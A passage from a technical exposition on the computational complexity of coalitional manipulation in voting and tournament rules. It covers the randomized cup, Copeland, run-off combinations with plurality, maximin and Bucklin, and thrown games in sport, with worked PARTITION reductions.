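Now suppose c has the bye, and x meets y in a quarterfinal in the other half of the draw. Of the remaining candidates, c could beat only z in its semifinal, and z can get there only by playing f. That leaves d and e for the last quarterfinal, which d wins. In the other semifinal, d meets the winner of x against y. If x won, x beats d and then loses the final to c. If y won, d beats y and then beats c. So c needs x to beat y. By the same reasoning, c needs y to beat z and z to beat x.

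Seven candidates can be drawn in 315 essentially different ways. Checking them all shows that c wins in six draws whatever happens among x, y and z, and in one more for each of their three pairwise results that agrees with the cycle. The full cycle therefore gives c a probability of 9/315, or about 2.9%, and any other outcome gives at most 8/315, or about 2.5%. If r is 8/315, the coalition succeeds exactly when it can create the cycle.

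Conitzer and colleagues make this as hard as PARTITION by giving each coalition member a weight of twice one of the listed numbers. For the list 7, 6, 5 and 4, the weights are 14, 12, 10 and 8, for a total of 44. On the ballots from outside the coalition, y leads x by 43, y leads z by 1 and z leads x by 1.

For x to beat y, every member must rank x above y. For y to beat z, members with at least half the weight must rank y above z, and for z to beat x, members with at least half the weight must rank z above x. No member can do both, because anyone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. So the coalition must split into two groups of weight 22. The members of weight 14 and 8 can vote x > y > z, and those of weight 12 and 10 can vote z > x > y. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by a single vote. If the weights cannot be split equally, the coalition cannot create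 the cycle.

Manipulating the randomized cup with seven candidates is therefore NP-complete. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a random schedule can make manipulation hard, and a cup used as a first round before another rule can have a similar effect. In this election, though, the coalition loses little by settling for an approximate answer. If all its members vote x > y > z, they secure two of the three results and a probability of 8/315, one draw in 315 short of the best possible.

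### Teams that throw games

In sport, the candidates themselves decide the contests. At the 2012 Olympics, four women's badminton pairs that had already qualified for the knockout phase tried to lose their last group matches to avoid strong opponents in the quarterfinals. All four were disqualified. Ding, Li and Wang (2026) cite this case in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* as an example of a format that rewards losing.

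Russell and Walsh assume that everyone knows who would win each game if both teams tried, and that teams in the coalition can lose on purpose but cannot play better than they normally do. For a cup with a fixed schedule, they adapt the algorithm for elections. A team can win a branch if it can win its own half and the other half has a possible winner that either would lose to it in a fair game or belongs to the coalition and can lose on purpose. There are no ballots to count, so this takes on the order of m² steps for m teams.

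The coalition may also want to throw as few games as possible, to avoid detection or save on bribes. The algorithm can keep a running count for this. The fewest thrown games with which team i can win a branch is the sum of

- the fewest needed for i to win its own half, and
- the smallest total, over all opponents i could face and beat, of the fewest games needed to bring that opponent through, plus one if the opponent must then lose to i on purpose.

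Suppose the schedule is ((a,b),(c,d)), c beats d, a beats b, and both a and b would beat c. A coalition of a and b must throw at least one game for c to win, and one is enough, since a can beat b and then deliberately lose the final to c. If b reached the final instead, the coalition would have to throw two games, a's against b and b's against c.

A round robin is the sporting version of Copeland. Russell and Walsh translate its manipulation into the question of whether a team can still finish first given the results so far. Games that the coalition cannot influence count as already played, and the others as still to come. If each game gives one point to the winner, the coalition first fixes c's total and then has to distribute the remaining wins so that no other team gets more. An algorithm for network flow, the problem of sending quantities through channels of limited capacity, does this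 in polynomial time. Giving each thrown game a weight of one and minimizing the total weight of the flow also finds the fewest games the coalition must throw.

An example with five teams, adapted from Russell and Walsh, shows why the choice of game matters.

| Team | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 |
| b | c, e | 2 |
| c | a, d | 2 |
| d | a, b, e | 3 |
| e | a, c | 2 |

Team d is willing to help c and must give up one win to do so. If d loses to b or e, that team moves up to three wins. If d loses to a instead, all five teams finish with two wins and c shares first place.

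The problem stays polynomial if the scoring system, after rescaling, distributes a fixed total of n points in each game and allows every whole-number split. Otherwise it is NP-complete. Win-or-lose scoring meets this condition, and so does chess, where a draw gives each player half a point. Football scoring does not, because a win distributes three points in total and a draw only two, one to each team. If the coalition only wants to get a team into the next stage, the problem is NP-hard under most playoff systems, whatever the scoring.

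### How a team's freedom differs from a voter's

A team can change only its own games, and only by losing them, whereas a voter has a say in every pairwise contest and can support either side. But a team can decide each game separately, while a voter's choices must all fit into one ranking. If x, y and z were three teams in a coalition, they could create the cycle from the seven-candidate election by agreeing which of them loses each game, without splitting any weights.

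Chess scoring corresponds to Copeland with α = 1/2. The complexity of manipulation by two voters of equal weight appears to still be open for this rule, but the problem is polynomial for teams, which don't have to produce a ranking.

Mattei, Goldsmith and Klapper (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bribery and Manipulation in Tournaments with Uncertain Information*, add that many hardness proofs for elections do not carry over to sport because they rely on adding voters who are not candidates. Seven teams play only 21 games, which have 2^21, or about two million, possible sets of results. Manipulation in sport can therefore be NP-complete only if the number of teams can grow.

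The algorithm fails, even when results are certain, if the organisers rearrange the remaining teams after each round so that the best plays the worst, or if they allow each team one defeat before eliminating it. A thrown game can then change who meets whom elsewhere, so the coalition cannot treat the branches separately. Russell and Walsh solve the problem for both formats in polynomial time when the coalition has a fixed size k. There are at most 2^k combinations of thrown games in each round and about log₂ m rounds with m teams, so there are roughly m^k plans to check, or 4,096 for 16 teams and three conspirators. They left the problem open for coalitions of unlimited size.

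### Uncertain results

Real matches have uncertain results, so Mattei and colleagues replace each known result with a probability. They ask whether a coalition can raise its favourite's chance of winning above a threshold by lowering its own members' chances in some games. For a fixed coalition plan, the favourite's chance of winning a cup is easy to compute round by round. A team's probability of surviving a round is its probability of reaching that round multiplied by its average chance of beating the opponents it might meet there, weighted by how likely each is to appear.

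Chaudhary, Molter and Zehavi (2024) settled an open question in *Adaptive Manipulation for Coalitions in Knockout Tournaments* by proving that finding the best plan is NP-hard. Their proof translates a logic problem like the one used for second-order Copeland into a cup. For each variable, a coalition player decides whether a "true" or a "false" player wins a small section of the draw. For each clause, another coalition player picks one of its literals in the same way. A variable player and a clause player then meet in a semifinal, and which two meet is random.

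The clause player wins this match only if its literal is false under the chosen value of that variable. The favourite goes straight to the final, where it beats every variable player and loses to every clause player, so it is certain to win exactly when the chosen values make every clause true. The coalition's choices have to work against every opponent that chance might produce, just as a single set of ballots in the randomized cup has to work for every draw. If results were certain, the coalition would need to prepare for only one opponent in each round.

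Chaudhary and colleagues also let the coalition wait for each round's results before deciding which games to throw next. The problem then becomes hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP by alternating "there is a choice" with "for every response". If the coalition has a fixed number of members, the problem can again be solved in polynomial time.

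### Pairs of teams in a random bracket

A random bracket also limits how much two teams can gain by fixing the match between them. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (2024) cites an earlier proof that the pair can raise its combined chance of winning by at most 1/3. No rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can guarantee a lower limit.

Three teams in a cycle show why. Their chances of winning add up to 1, so some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/3. In a cycle of three, the loser of any match beats the third team, so reversing the result of that pair's match makes its loser a Condorcet winner and raises the pair's combined chance to 1.

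The limit of 1/3 is less reassuring for pairs that start with little chance of winning. Ding and colleagues note that under a random bracket, a pair with no chance can gain one by fixing its match, so there is no limit on the gain as a ratio. Another random format, Randomized Death Match, repeatedly draws two of the surviving teams and eliminates the loser of their match. Ding and colleagues prove that under this format a pair can never multiply its combined chance by more than 3/2, and the three-team cycle shows that this is the best possible limit.

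## Copeland and cup combined by a run-off

The run-off combination X + Y applies two voting rules to the same ballots and, if they elect different candidates, holds a run-off between them. Narodytska and colleagues proposed it because they saw voting rules as different opinions about who should win, and thought several opinions may be better than one. They proved that with three candidates, weighted votes and all ties going to c, a coalition can solve the manipulation problem for Copeland + cup in polynomial time. Under the same conditions the problem is NP-complete for Copeland alone, so in this case adding a second rule makes a manipulation easier to find.

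### How the combination works

The winner of X + Y comes out of three steps.

1. Apply X and Y to the ballots. If both elect the same candidate, that candidate wins.
2. If they elect different candidates, delete everyone else from the ballots and apply X + Y to those who remain.
3. If this eliminates nobody, use a tie-break.

The run-off uses the rankings voters have already submitted. Between two candidates, Copeland and the cup both elect the majority's choice, so the run-off is the pairwise contest between the Copeland winner and the cup winner.

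With three candidates and no tied contests, the combination can elect a different candidate from Copeland or the cup only when there is a majority cycle. In a cycle, Copeland elects whoever the tie-break favours, and the cup elects the candidate who sits out the first match. If these candidates are different, the one who beats the other wins the run-off.

Narodytska and colleagues prove that a combination of rules X and Y has certain properties if just one of the rules and the tie-break have them. One of these properties is Condorcet consistency, which requires a Condorcet winner to win whenever one exists. If X is Condorcet consistent, a Condorcet winner wins under X, reaches the run-off and beats any other candidate Y elects. Another is the Condorcet loser criterion, under which a Condorcet loser never wins. If X meets this criterion but Y elects the Condorcet loser, that candidate loses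 the run-off to X's winner.

The condition on the tie-break matters mainly for combinations of three or more rules. Three rules may elect three different candidates, and may again elect three different candidates when applied to those three alone. The second step then eliminates nobody, and the tie-break could pick a Condorcet loser. Under Copeland + cup, only a tied run-off needs a tie-break, and a Condorcet winner or loser never ties with another candidate. Copeland and cup also each have both properties on their own.

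Two rules combined by a run-off elect the same winner in either order, but with three rules the winner can depend on which two are combined first. Narodytska and colleagues show this with a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Their rules X, Y and Z all elect the candidate with the most first places, and they break a three-way tie in favour of x, y and z respectively. Combining X and Y first elects x, who then loses the run-off to Z's winner, z. Combining Y and Z first elects y, who then loses to X's winner, x. Three Copeland rules with these tie-breaks would give the same results, because each candidate in the cycle has one win and so all three tie.

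A combination can also lose a property that both its rules have. A rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on a ballot, with the other candidates left in order, never makes that candidate lose. Plurality, which counts first places, is monotonic, and so is Borda, which with three candidates gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Narodytska and colleagues show that their combination is not, using 16 voters:

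- 6 voters: b > c > a
- 4 voters: c > a > b
- 3 voters: a > b > c
- 3 voters: a > c > b

Candidate c wins under Borda with 17 points. Candidates a and b have six first places each, and the plurality tie goes to a, so c meets a in the run-off and wins by 10 to 6. If one of the last three voters moves c up and votes c > a > b, a has only five first places and b wins under plurality. Then b beats c in the run-off by 9 to 7, so c loses the election because a voter ranked it higher.

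### Why the coalition can rank c first

The proof by Narodytska and colleagues assumes that every coalition member ranks c first. The plurality and Borda example is why this assumption needs justification. For Copeland + cup with three candidates, it is safe as long as c wins all its ties and a tied contest earns α < 1 points. A fixed order settles ties between the other two candidates.

Suppose the coalition casts ballots that elect c, and every member then moves c to the top without changing the order of a and b. The contest between a and b is unchanged, and c does at least as well as before against each of them.

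If c now loses to neither rival, it wins or ties every match it plays, so it wins the cup. It wins any run-off for the same reason. c cannot have lost to both rivals before the change, because then neither rule would have elected it.

In the remaining case, c loses to one rival, a, both before and after the change, and at least ties b both times. Every cup match then has the same winner as before. The Copeland result can change only if c used to tie with b and now beats it, which adds 1 − α to c's score and takes α from b's. If Copeland elected c before, it still does. It cannot have elected a before, because a would have beaten c in the run-off.

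If Copeland elected b, then b must have beaten a. Candidate a had a point for beating c, so if a and b had tied, a would have had 1 + α points and b only 2α. Now that c beats b, the three candidates form a cycle with one win each, and c wins the tie-break. So raising c has not hurt it in any of these situations.

### The three cases

Once every coalition member ranks c first, c's two contests are settled, and the coalition can influence only the contest between a and b.

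If c loses to both rivals, it is the Condorcet loser. Neither rule can elect it, so it never reaches the run-off and the coalition cannot succeed.

If c loses to neither rival, it wins the cup under every agenda and then wins any run-off, so the coalition can rank a and b in either order.

In the third case, c loses to a but beats or ties b. If either rule elects a, then a reaches the run-off or wins outright, and c cannot win. So the coalition needs one rule to elect c and the other to elect c or b. How it can do this depends on the agenda.

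- Under ((a,b),c), c wins the cup if b eliminates a in the first match. If a gets through, it beats c in the final.
- Under ((a,c),b), a eliminates c in the first match, so c has to win under Copeland. The coalition also needs b to beat a in the final.
- Under ((b,c),a), c gets past b and loses the final to a. Since a wins the cup whatever happens between a and b, the coalition cannot succeed.

The coalition has the same interest under Copeland. If a beats b as well as c, a is the Condorcet winner. If b beats a and c beats b, the cycle produces a tie, which c wins. If b beats a but only ties with c, Copeland elects b, and c can face b in a run-off without losing.

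All members should therefore vote c > b > a. The table shows whether c wins the combined election for each possible result of the other two contests. Ties between a and b go to b, as in the published proof. "Wins only" means a tied contest earns no points.

| a against b | c against b | ((a,b),c) | ((a,c),b) | ((b,c),a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b wins | c wins | Yes | Yes | No |
| b wins | Tie | Yes | No | No |
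| Tie | c wins | Wins only | Wins only | No |
| Tie | Tie | No | No | No |
| a wins | Either | No | No | No |

A better result for b against a never turns a "yes" into a "no". If ties between a and b go to a instead, c wins in fewer of these situations, but c > b > a is still the best ballot.

### Testing two ballots

The coalition can test whether a manipulation exists by computing the winner twice, once with every member voting c > a > b and once with every member voting c > b > a. If c wins either time, those votes are a successful manipulation, and otherwise none exists. The coalition therefore does not need to know in advance which rival is a.

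The coalition can also skip the two counts and compare its total weight, K, with the outside margins D(x,y), where D(x,y) is again x's lead over y on the outside ballots. For α strictly between 0 and 1, the answer is as follows.

| Outside leads | Can the coalition elect c? |
|---|---|
| D(a,c) > K and D(b,c) > K | No |
| D(a,c) ≤ K and D(b,c) ≤ K | Yes |
| D(a,c) > K and D(b,c) ≤ K, agenda ((a,b),c) | Yes, if D(a,b) < K |
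| D(a,c) > K and D(b,c) ≤ K, agenda ((a,c),b) | Yes, if D(a,b) < K and D(b,c) < K |
| D(a,c) > K and D(b,c) ≤ K, agenda ((b,c),a) | No |

If b is the rival who beats c, a and b swap places throughout, including in the agenda. With wins-only scoring, a few of the strict inequalities become weak, depending on who wins ties between a and b.

### One election under three agendas

Suppose the outside ballots are:

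- 4 voters: a > c > b
- 3 voters: b > a > c
- 1 voter: c > b > a

The coalition has a total weight of 3, and its members truly prefer c to a and a to b. They can vote sincerely or move b above a.

| Contest | Outside ballots | With c > a > b | With c > b > a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 7–1 | 7–4 | 7–4 |
| c against b | 5–3 | 8–3 | 8–3 |
| a against b | 4–4 | 7–4 | 4–7 |

If the coalition votes sincerely, a beats both rivals and is the Condorcet winner, so it wins under Copeland, the cup with any agenda, and the combination.

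If the coalition votes c > b > a, then b beats a. Since a still beats c and c still beats b, this creates a majority cycle. Each candidate has one Copeland win, so the outcome depends on the tie-break as well as the agenda. The next table gives the winner for each combination of tie-break and agenda.

| Copeland tie goes to | Copeland alone | Combined, ((a,b),c) | Combined, ((a,c),b) | Combined, ((b,c),a) |
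|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | c | c | a |
| b | b | c | b | b |
| a | a | a | b | a |
| (Cup alone) | – | c | b | a |

The theorem covers the row in which c wins the Copeland tie. Under ((a,b),c), both rules elect c. Under ((a,c),b), a eliminates c from the cup but then loses the final to b, because the coalition has moved b up. This eliminates a, the only candidate c could not beat. Copeland has elected c, so c meets b in the run-off and wins by 8 to 3.

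Under ((b,c),a), a wins the cup and then beats c in the run-off by 7 to 4, so the winner is the same as under sincere voting. By the theorem, no other set of coalition ballots would elect c either.

When c wins the tie, the same false ballot elects c under all three agendas with Copeland alone, two with the combination and one with the cup alone. If officials draw the agenda by lot after the vote, c has a 2/3 chance of winning under the combination and a 1/3 chance under the cup. Adding the cup to Copeland makes the coalition less likely to succeed in this election, even though it makes the manipulation problem easier to solve in general.

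In the other two rows, someone else wins the Copeland tie. The ballot c > b > a still elects c in one of the six combined elections, where c wins the cup and then beats b. In three of the six, it elects b, the coalition's last choice, although sincere voting would have elected a. A coalition that does not know the tie-break or the agenda therefore risks electing b by ranking b above a.

### The scores in the published proof

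Narodytska and colleagues define a candidate's Copeland score as the number of contests it wins. But in the last case of their proof, they argue that if c loses to a, c can win under Copeland only if all three candidates score 0. In a cycle, every candidate has one win and one loss, so each scores 1 under their definition. The score would be 0 under the definition by Conitzer and colleagues, who subtract losses from wins. The preprint that Narodytska and colleagues posted in March 2012 has the same mismatch.

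The two definitions can give different winners when a contest is tied. Suppose two outside voters rank a > c > b, one ranks b > a > c, and the coalition's single voter votes c > b > a. Then a beats c by 3 to 1, c beats b by 3 to 1, and a and b tie at 2–2. If only wins count, a and c have one point each, and c wins the tie-break. If each loss also subtracts a point, a has +1, c has 0 and b has −1, so a wins under Copeland.

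The agenda is ((a,b),c) and ties between a and b go to b, so c wins the cup. The combination therefore elects c if only wins count. If losses count too, a meets c in the run-off and beats it, and no other ballot helps the voter.

The proof's claim that b must beat a is therefore correct if the Copeland score is wins minus losses, but too strict if the score counts only wins, because a tie can then be enough. The conclusion that the coalition should vote c > b > a is correct for both scores, since the argument above covers every α below 1.

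The published cases also omit elections in which c ties with one or both rivals and loses to neither. They cover only c as a Condorcet loser, c as a Condorcet winner, and c losing to exactly one rival. The gap is easy to close, because c still wins the cup when all its ties go in its favour. The omitted elections matter because they include those that make Copeland hard to manipulate on its own.

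### How the cup removes the hard case

Narodytska and colleagues list Copeland among the rules that a coalition can manipulate in polynomial time with three candidates and weighted votes. That is true of the version in Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm's *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, where losses are subtracted from wins and c must be certain to win. But when all ties go to c, the coalition only needs c to tie for first, and Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for every α below 1.

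The hard elections are those in which c ties with both rivals and the coalition must also make a and b tie. In the earlier example, two outside voters, each of weight 11, vote a > b > c and b > a > c. A coalition with weights of 8, 7, 5 and 2 cannot elect c there under Copeland alone, because it cannot split its weight equally between a and b.

Under Copeland + cup, the coalition members can all vote c > a > b. Candidate a then beats b by 33 to 11 and wins under Copeland. Candidate c wins the cup because each match it plays is a tie that goes to c. The run-off between a and c is a 22–22 tie that also goes to c, so the coalition succeeds without solving PARTITION.

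With three candidates and ties going to c, adding the cup turns an NP-complete manipulation problem into one solvable in polynomial time. This follows from the two results together, though neither paper draws the conclusion. The cup gives c another way into the run-off without making it easier to win under Copeland. In the elections that are hard under Copeland, c cannot lose to any opponent it would meet in the run-off.

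Narodytska and colleagues use the same idea with two rules they invented. Each rule elects one of two special candidates, depending on whether the ballots encode a solution to a logic problem, and the two rules always make opposite choices. Each rule is NP-hard to manipulate alone. When they are combined, both special candidates reach the run-off either way, so the coalition only has to win a majority vote between them. This can also happen with familiar rules, as in Copeland + cup.

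*Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) studies a different kind of run-off, in which candidates who tie for first place go into a second round under the same rule. The second round makes manipulation easier to compute for some artificial rules the researchers constructed, but not for any of the well-known rules they analysed. For some of those, it makes manipulation harder. Only winners under that single rule enter the second round, so a candidate who fails under it cannot qualify another way.

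The method for Copeland + cup also works if voters may rank candidates as equal. Manipulating Copeland alone is still NP-complete with such ballots, but in the election that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra used to prove this, c again ties with both rivals and therefore wins once the cup is added. In the remaining case, the coalition wants to maximize support for c over both rivals and for b over a, which its members can do by all voting c > b > a.

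### When a tie is worth as much as a win

The argument for ranking c first fails under Copeland-1, where a tied contest earns a full point. In the four-voter election above, the ballot c > b > a now gives candidate a two points and the others one each, so a wins under Copeland and then beats c in the run-off. The coalition's voter can elect c only by putting b first. With the ballot b > c > a, b ties with both rivals. Candidates a and b then have two points each, and b wins under Copeland on the tie-break. In the cup, b wins its tie with a and then loses its tie with c. The run-off between b and c is also tied, and c wins it on the tie-break.

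This makes the weighted problem NP-complete, by a construction that is not in any of these papers. Suppose the agenda is ((a,b),c), ties go to c first and then to b, and the outside ballots are:

| Weight | In general | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | K | a > b > c |
| 12 | K + 1 | a > c > b |
| 1 | 1 | b > a > c |

Here K is half of the coalition's weight. With coalition weights of 7, 6, 5 and 4, a has 24 votes against c, and the coalition can give c at most 22. On the outside ballots a leads b by 23 to 1, so b can at best tie. Candidate a therefore has two points whatever the coalition does, and c has at most one.

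To keep a out of the run-off, the coalition must bring b up to two points as well. All members must rank b above a, and b and c must tie, because b needs to avoid losing to c to reach two points and c would lose the cup if it lost to b. They start level at 12–12, so members with a total weight of 11 must vote b > c > a and the others c > b > a. The members of weight 7 and 4 can form one group and those of weight 6 and 5 the other. With weights of 8, 7, 5 and 2, the coalition fails because no group of members has a total weight of 11.

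Copeland-1 and the cup are each easy to manipulate with three candidates. Combining them makes manipulation harder, whereas for every α below 1, combining Copeland-α with the cup makes it easier.

### When ties go against c

The theorem also depends on c winning ties. Suppose only wins count, the agenda is ((a,c),b), and ties go to b first, then a, then c. The outside ballots are a > c > b and b > a > c, each with weight 11. Faliszewski and colleagues used these ballots for the unique-winner goal at α = 0. The coalition's weights add up to 22.

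The coalition can at best make c tie with a, and a wins that tie, so c loses the first match of the cup. To be elected, c must win under Copeland, where it can have at most one win, over b. Because c loses every tie for first place, neither a nor b can have a win. The coalition must therefore rank c above a on every ballot and make a and b tie by splitting its weight equally between ballots that rank a above b and ballots that rank b above a.

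If the coalition can do so with every member ranking c first, Copeland elects c and the cup elects b, who wins the final against a on a tie-break. Candidate c then beats b in the run-off by 33 to 11. Deciding whether the coalition can win is again as hard as PARTITION. This construction also goes beyond the published theorem, which assumes that ties go to c.

### A fourth candidate

Narodytska and colleagues prove the theorem only for three candidates. Unless P = NP, it does not extend to four, even if all ties involving c go to c. With three candidates, c loses to at most one rival in any election it can win, and the coalition then knows which of the other two to help. With four, the coalition may need two of c's rivals to tie with each other.

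The following election, which is not from their paper, shows this for every α below 1. The agenda is ((b,c),(a,d)), and ties go to c first, then a, b and d. The coalition's weights are again 7, 6, 5 and 4, so K is 11.

| Weight | In general | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | K + 1 | c > a > d > b |
| 12 | K + 1 | a > d > b > c |
| 12 | K + 1 | d > b > c > a |
| 12 | K + 1 | b > c > a > d |
| 11 | K | d > c > a > b |
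| 11 | K | b > a > d > c |

On these ballots c beats a, a beats d, d beats b and b beats c, each by 47 to 23. The coalition has a weight of 22, so it cannot overturn these margins of 24. Candidate d leads c by 46 to 24, so c can tie d if every coalition member ranks c above d. Candidates a and b are tied at 35 to 35.

Candidate c loses to b in the first round of the cup, so it must win under Copeland. To do this, c must tie with d, because otherwise d has two wins and c only one. The tie gives c 1 + α points. Candidates a and b each have one win before they face each other, and a winner of that contest would have two points and finish ahead of c. The coalition must therefore make a and b tie by splitting into two groups of weight 11 each.

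All four candidates then have 1 + α points, and c wins the tie-break under Copeland. In the cup, a and b tie in the final, and a wins the tie-break. Candidate c then beats a in the run-off and wins the election. If the weights are 8, 7, 5 and 2, they cannot be split equally, and the coalition cannot elect c. Since the same construction works for any list of whole numbers with an even sum, manipulating Copeland + cup with four candidates is NP-complete.

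## Copeland or cup combined with plurality, maximin or Bucklin

Narodytska and colleagues also combined Copeland and the cup with plurality, maximin and Bucklin. Manipulation stays easy with Bucklin, except in one group of elections with ties, but becomes NP-complete with plurality or maximin. In those two cases, the coalition may have to help one of c's rivals into the run-off without helping it so much that it beats c.

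### Five rules and their combinations

The three new rules choose a winner as follows.

- Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places.
- Maximin looks at each candidate's worst pairwise contest. A candidate's score is the smallest N(i,j) over all its opponents j, and the highest score wins.
- Bucklin elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. If there is none, it counts first and second places together, then the first three places, and so on until some candidate passes half. Candidates who pass half at the same stage tie.

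With three candidates, weighted votes and all ties going to c, a coalition can manipulate each of these rules alone in polynomial time. Under plurality, the members rank c first and check whether c wins.

For maximin, Conitzer and colleagues prove that identical ballots suffice. Once every member ranks c first, c has a fixed score s, and a rival can overtake c only by getting more than s against both its opponents. If both rivals get more than s against c, then s is less than half the total weight. At least one rival gets half or more against the other, so it overtakes c. If only one rival gets more than s against c, all members can rank that rival last. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that manipulating maximin alone is NP-complete with four candidates.

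Narodytska and colleagues wrote their own proof for Bucklin because they could not find one in the literature. Ranking c first gives the rivals, a and b, as few first places as possible. If neither rival has a majority of first places, c wins whenever it is first or second on more than half the ballots. The order of a and b below c does not affect this.

They then classified every pair of rules for three candidates and weighted votes. Combining a rule with itself changes nothing, so the diagonal of the table shows each rule alone.

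| | Plurality | Maximin | Copeland | Cup | Bucklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximin | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Copeland | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Cup | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Bucklin | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

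### Why Bucklin fits the argument from Condorcet status

For Copeland + cup, the coalition could rank c first and then count the rivals that beat c. The same method works for cup + Bucklin, and for Copeland + Bucklin with one exception.

If c loses to both rivals, it cannot win. Bucklin can elect a Condorcet loser, but the other rule cannot, so c has to face a run-off and loses it. Suppose eight outside voters cast these ballots:

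- 3 voters: a > c > b
- 3 voters: b > c > a
- 1 voter: a > b > c
- 1 voter: b > a > c

A ninth voter who wants c to win votes c > a > b. No candidate has a majority of first places, and c is in first or second place on seven ballots, so Bucklin alone elects c with the help of the tie-break. But c loses to both a and b by 5 to 4, and a also beats b, so a wins when Bucklin is combined with Copeland or the cup.

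If c loses to a and beats b, ballots with more than half the total weight rank c above b, and therefore first or second. Bucklin then elects c unless a has a majority of first places. Such a majority would make a the Condorcet winner, and the coalition could not prevent it because its members already rank c first. Otherwise c is in the run-off, and the coalition only needs to stop the other rule from electing a. All members should vote c > b > a, as under Copeland + cup. This is also the best ballot if c only ties with b, because ranking b above a never helps a under Bucklin.

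If c loses to neither rival, the cup elects c, and c wins any run-off. Copeland + Bucklin usually gives the same result, except when exactly half the weight ranks c first and the other half ranks it last. Then c ties with both rivals, and Bucklin elects someone else because c is in the top two places on only half the ballots by weight. In that case, c can win only if Copeland elects it.

The earlier hard election for Copeland, in which the two outside voters vote a > b > c and b > a > c, is of this kind. Bucklin can't elect c there, so the coalition still has to split its weight equally to make a and b tie, and c then wins the tied run-off. Copeland + Bucklin is therefore NP-complete for every α below 1, including the wins-only scoring that Narodytska and colleagues define. Their proof leaves out these tied elections, which doesn't affect the result for Copeland + cup but does affect it here.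 The published entry is correct if no contest can tie, or if Copeland counts c's ties as wins.

Narodytska and Walsh, two of the three researchers who produced the table, later listed Copeland alone as NP-hard under these conditions in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, citing Faliszewski and colleagues.

Bucklin also becomes hard if ties go against c, as Narodytska and colleagues state without proof. Suppose the outside ballots are a > c > b and b > c > a, each with weight 11, and the coalition has weights of 7, 6, 5 and 4. No candidate can win on first places unless the coalition gives a rival a majority. When second places are added, c must pass half the total weight and neither rival may do so. Each rival already has 11 and can have at most 22, so the coalition must divide its second places equally between them, or give a rival some first places while keeping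 the same balance.

### Plurality and cup

The proof for plurality + cup is a reduction from PARTITION. For the list 7, 6, 5 and 4, with sum 2K = 22, the coalition has four members with weights 14, 12, 10 and 8, which total 4K = 44. The agenda is ((a,b),c), and ties go to c first, then to a, then to b. In this election and those that follow, b is the rival who beats c, and a is the one c can beat.

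| Weight | In general | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 4K | a > b > c |
| 44 | 4K | a > c > b |
| 11 | K | b > a > c |
| 99 | 9K | b > c > a |

On these ballots, b has 154 votes against c. Even if every coalition member ranks c above b, c gets only 88 votes, so the coalition must keep b out of the run-off.

Candidate c cannot win under plurality, because it has no first places and can get at most 44, while b already has 110 and a has 88. Since b must not win under plurality, a has to. To catch up with b, a needs at least 22 of the coalition's weight in first places.

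The cup must therefore elect c. c must face a in the final, because c would lose to b. The outside voters divide 99–99 between a and c, so members with at least half the coalition's weight, again 22, must rank c above a. A member who ranks a first cannot do this, and the coalition's total weight is 44, so members with weight exactly 22 must rank a first and those with the other 22 must rank c above a.

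The members of weight 14 and 8 can vote a > c > b, and those of weight 12 and 10 can vote c > a > b. The election then runs as follows.

1. Candidates a and b have 110 first places each, and plurality elects a on the tie-break.
2. In the cup, a beats b by 132 to 110.
3. The final between a and c is a 121–121 tie, which c wins.
4. The run-off is the same contest again, so c wins the election.

The requirement on the match between a and b is easier to meet than the other two. For a to survive the match, at least 33 (3K) of the coalition's weight must rank a above b, and in these ballots all 44 does.

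The next table shows what happens when some members vote a > c > b and the rest vote c > a > b.

| Weight ranking a first | Plurality winner | Cup winner | Combined winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 22 | b | c | b |
| Exactly 22 | a | c | c |
| More than 22 | a | a | a |

For the list 8, 7, 5 and 2, the weights are 16, 14, 10 and 4. No group of members weighs exactly 22, half the total, and the nearest possible weights are 20 and 24. With 20, b wins under plurality and then beats c. With 24, a wins under both rules. The coalition can elect c exactly when the original list can be split into two parts with equal sums.

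The coalition's problem would be easy to solve under either rule alone. Plurality cannot elect c in this election, and the cup elects c if everyone in the coalition votes c > a > b. But when the two rules are combined, those votes let b into the run-off.

Narodytska and colleagues print only the cup version of this proof and describe the others as similar but longer. The same election works unchanged for plurality + Bucklin. Counted by weight, the outside voters alone put c in the top two places on 143 of the 242 ballots, so Bucklin elects c if nobody has a majority of first places. Plurality must still elect a, and c must still at least tie with a in the run-off, so the coalition again needs to split into 22 and 22.

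### Copeland and plurality

This election does not work for Copeland. After an equal split, a beats b and ties with c, and b beats c, so Copeland elects a. The published proof for Copeland + plurality therefore uses different ballots, including one extra vote that lets c beat a.

| Weight | In general | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 7K | b > c > a |
| 11 | K | b > a > c |
| 44 | 4K | a > c > b |
| 22 | 2K | a > b > c |
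| 1 | 1 | c > a > b |

The coalition again has weights of 14, 12, 10 and 8. It can't overturn b's lead over c, and it can't make c win under plurality, where b has 88 first places, a has 66 and c has one. So a must win under plurality, which takes at least 22 of the coalition's weight.

Copeland must then elect c. Since c loses to b, it has to beat a. On the outside ballots, c leads a by 78 to 77. The total weight is 199, so c needs 100 votes, and at least 22 of them must come from the coalition. Again, exactly half the coalition must rank a first and the other half must rank c above a.

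If all members also rank b last, a beats b by 111 to 88, b beats c by 110 to 89, and c beats a by 100 to 99. The three candidates form a majority cycle, and c wins under Copeland on the tie-break, then beats a in the run-off.

### Why one ballot no longer suffices

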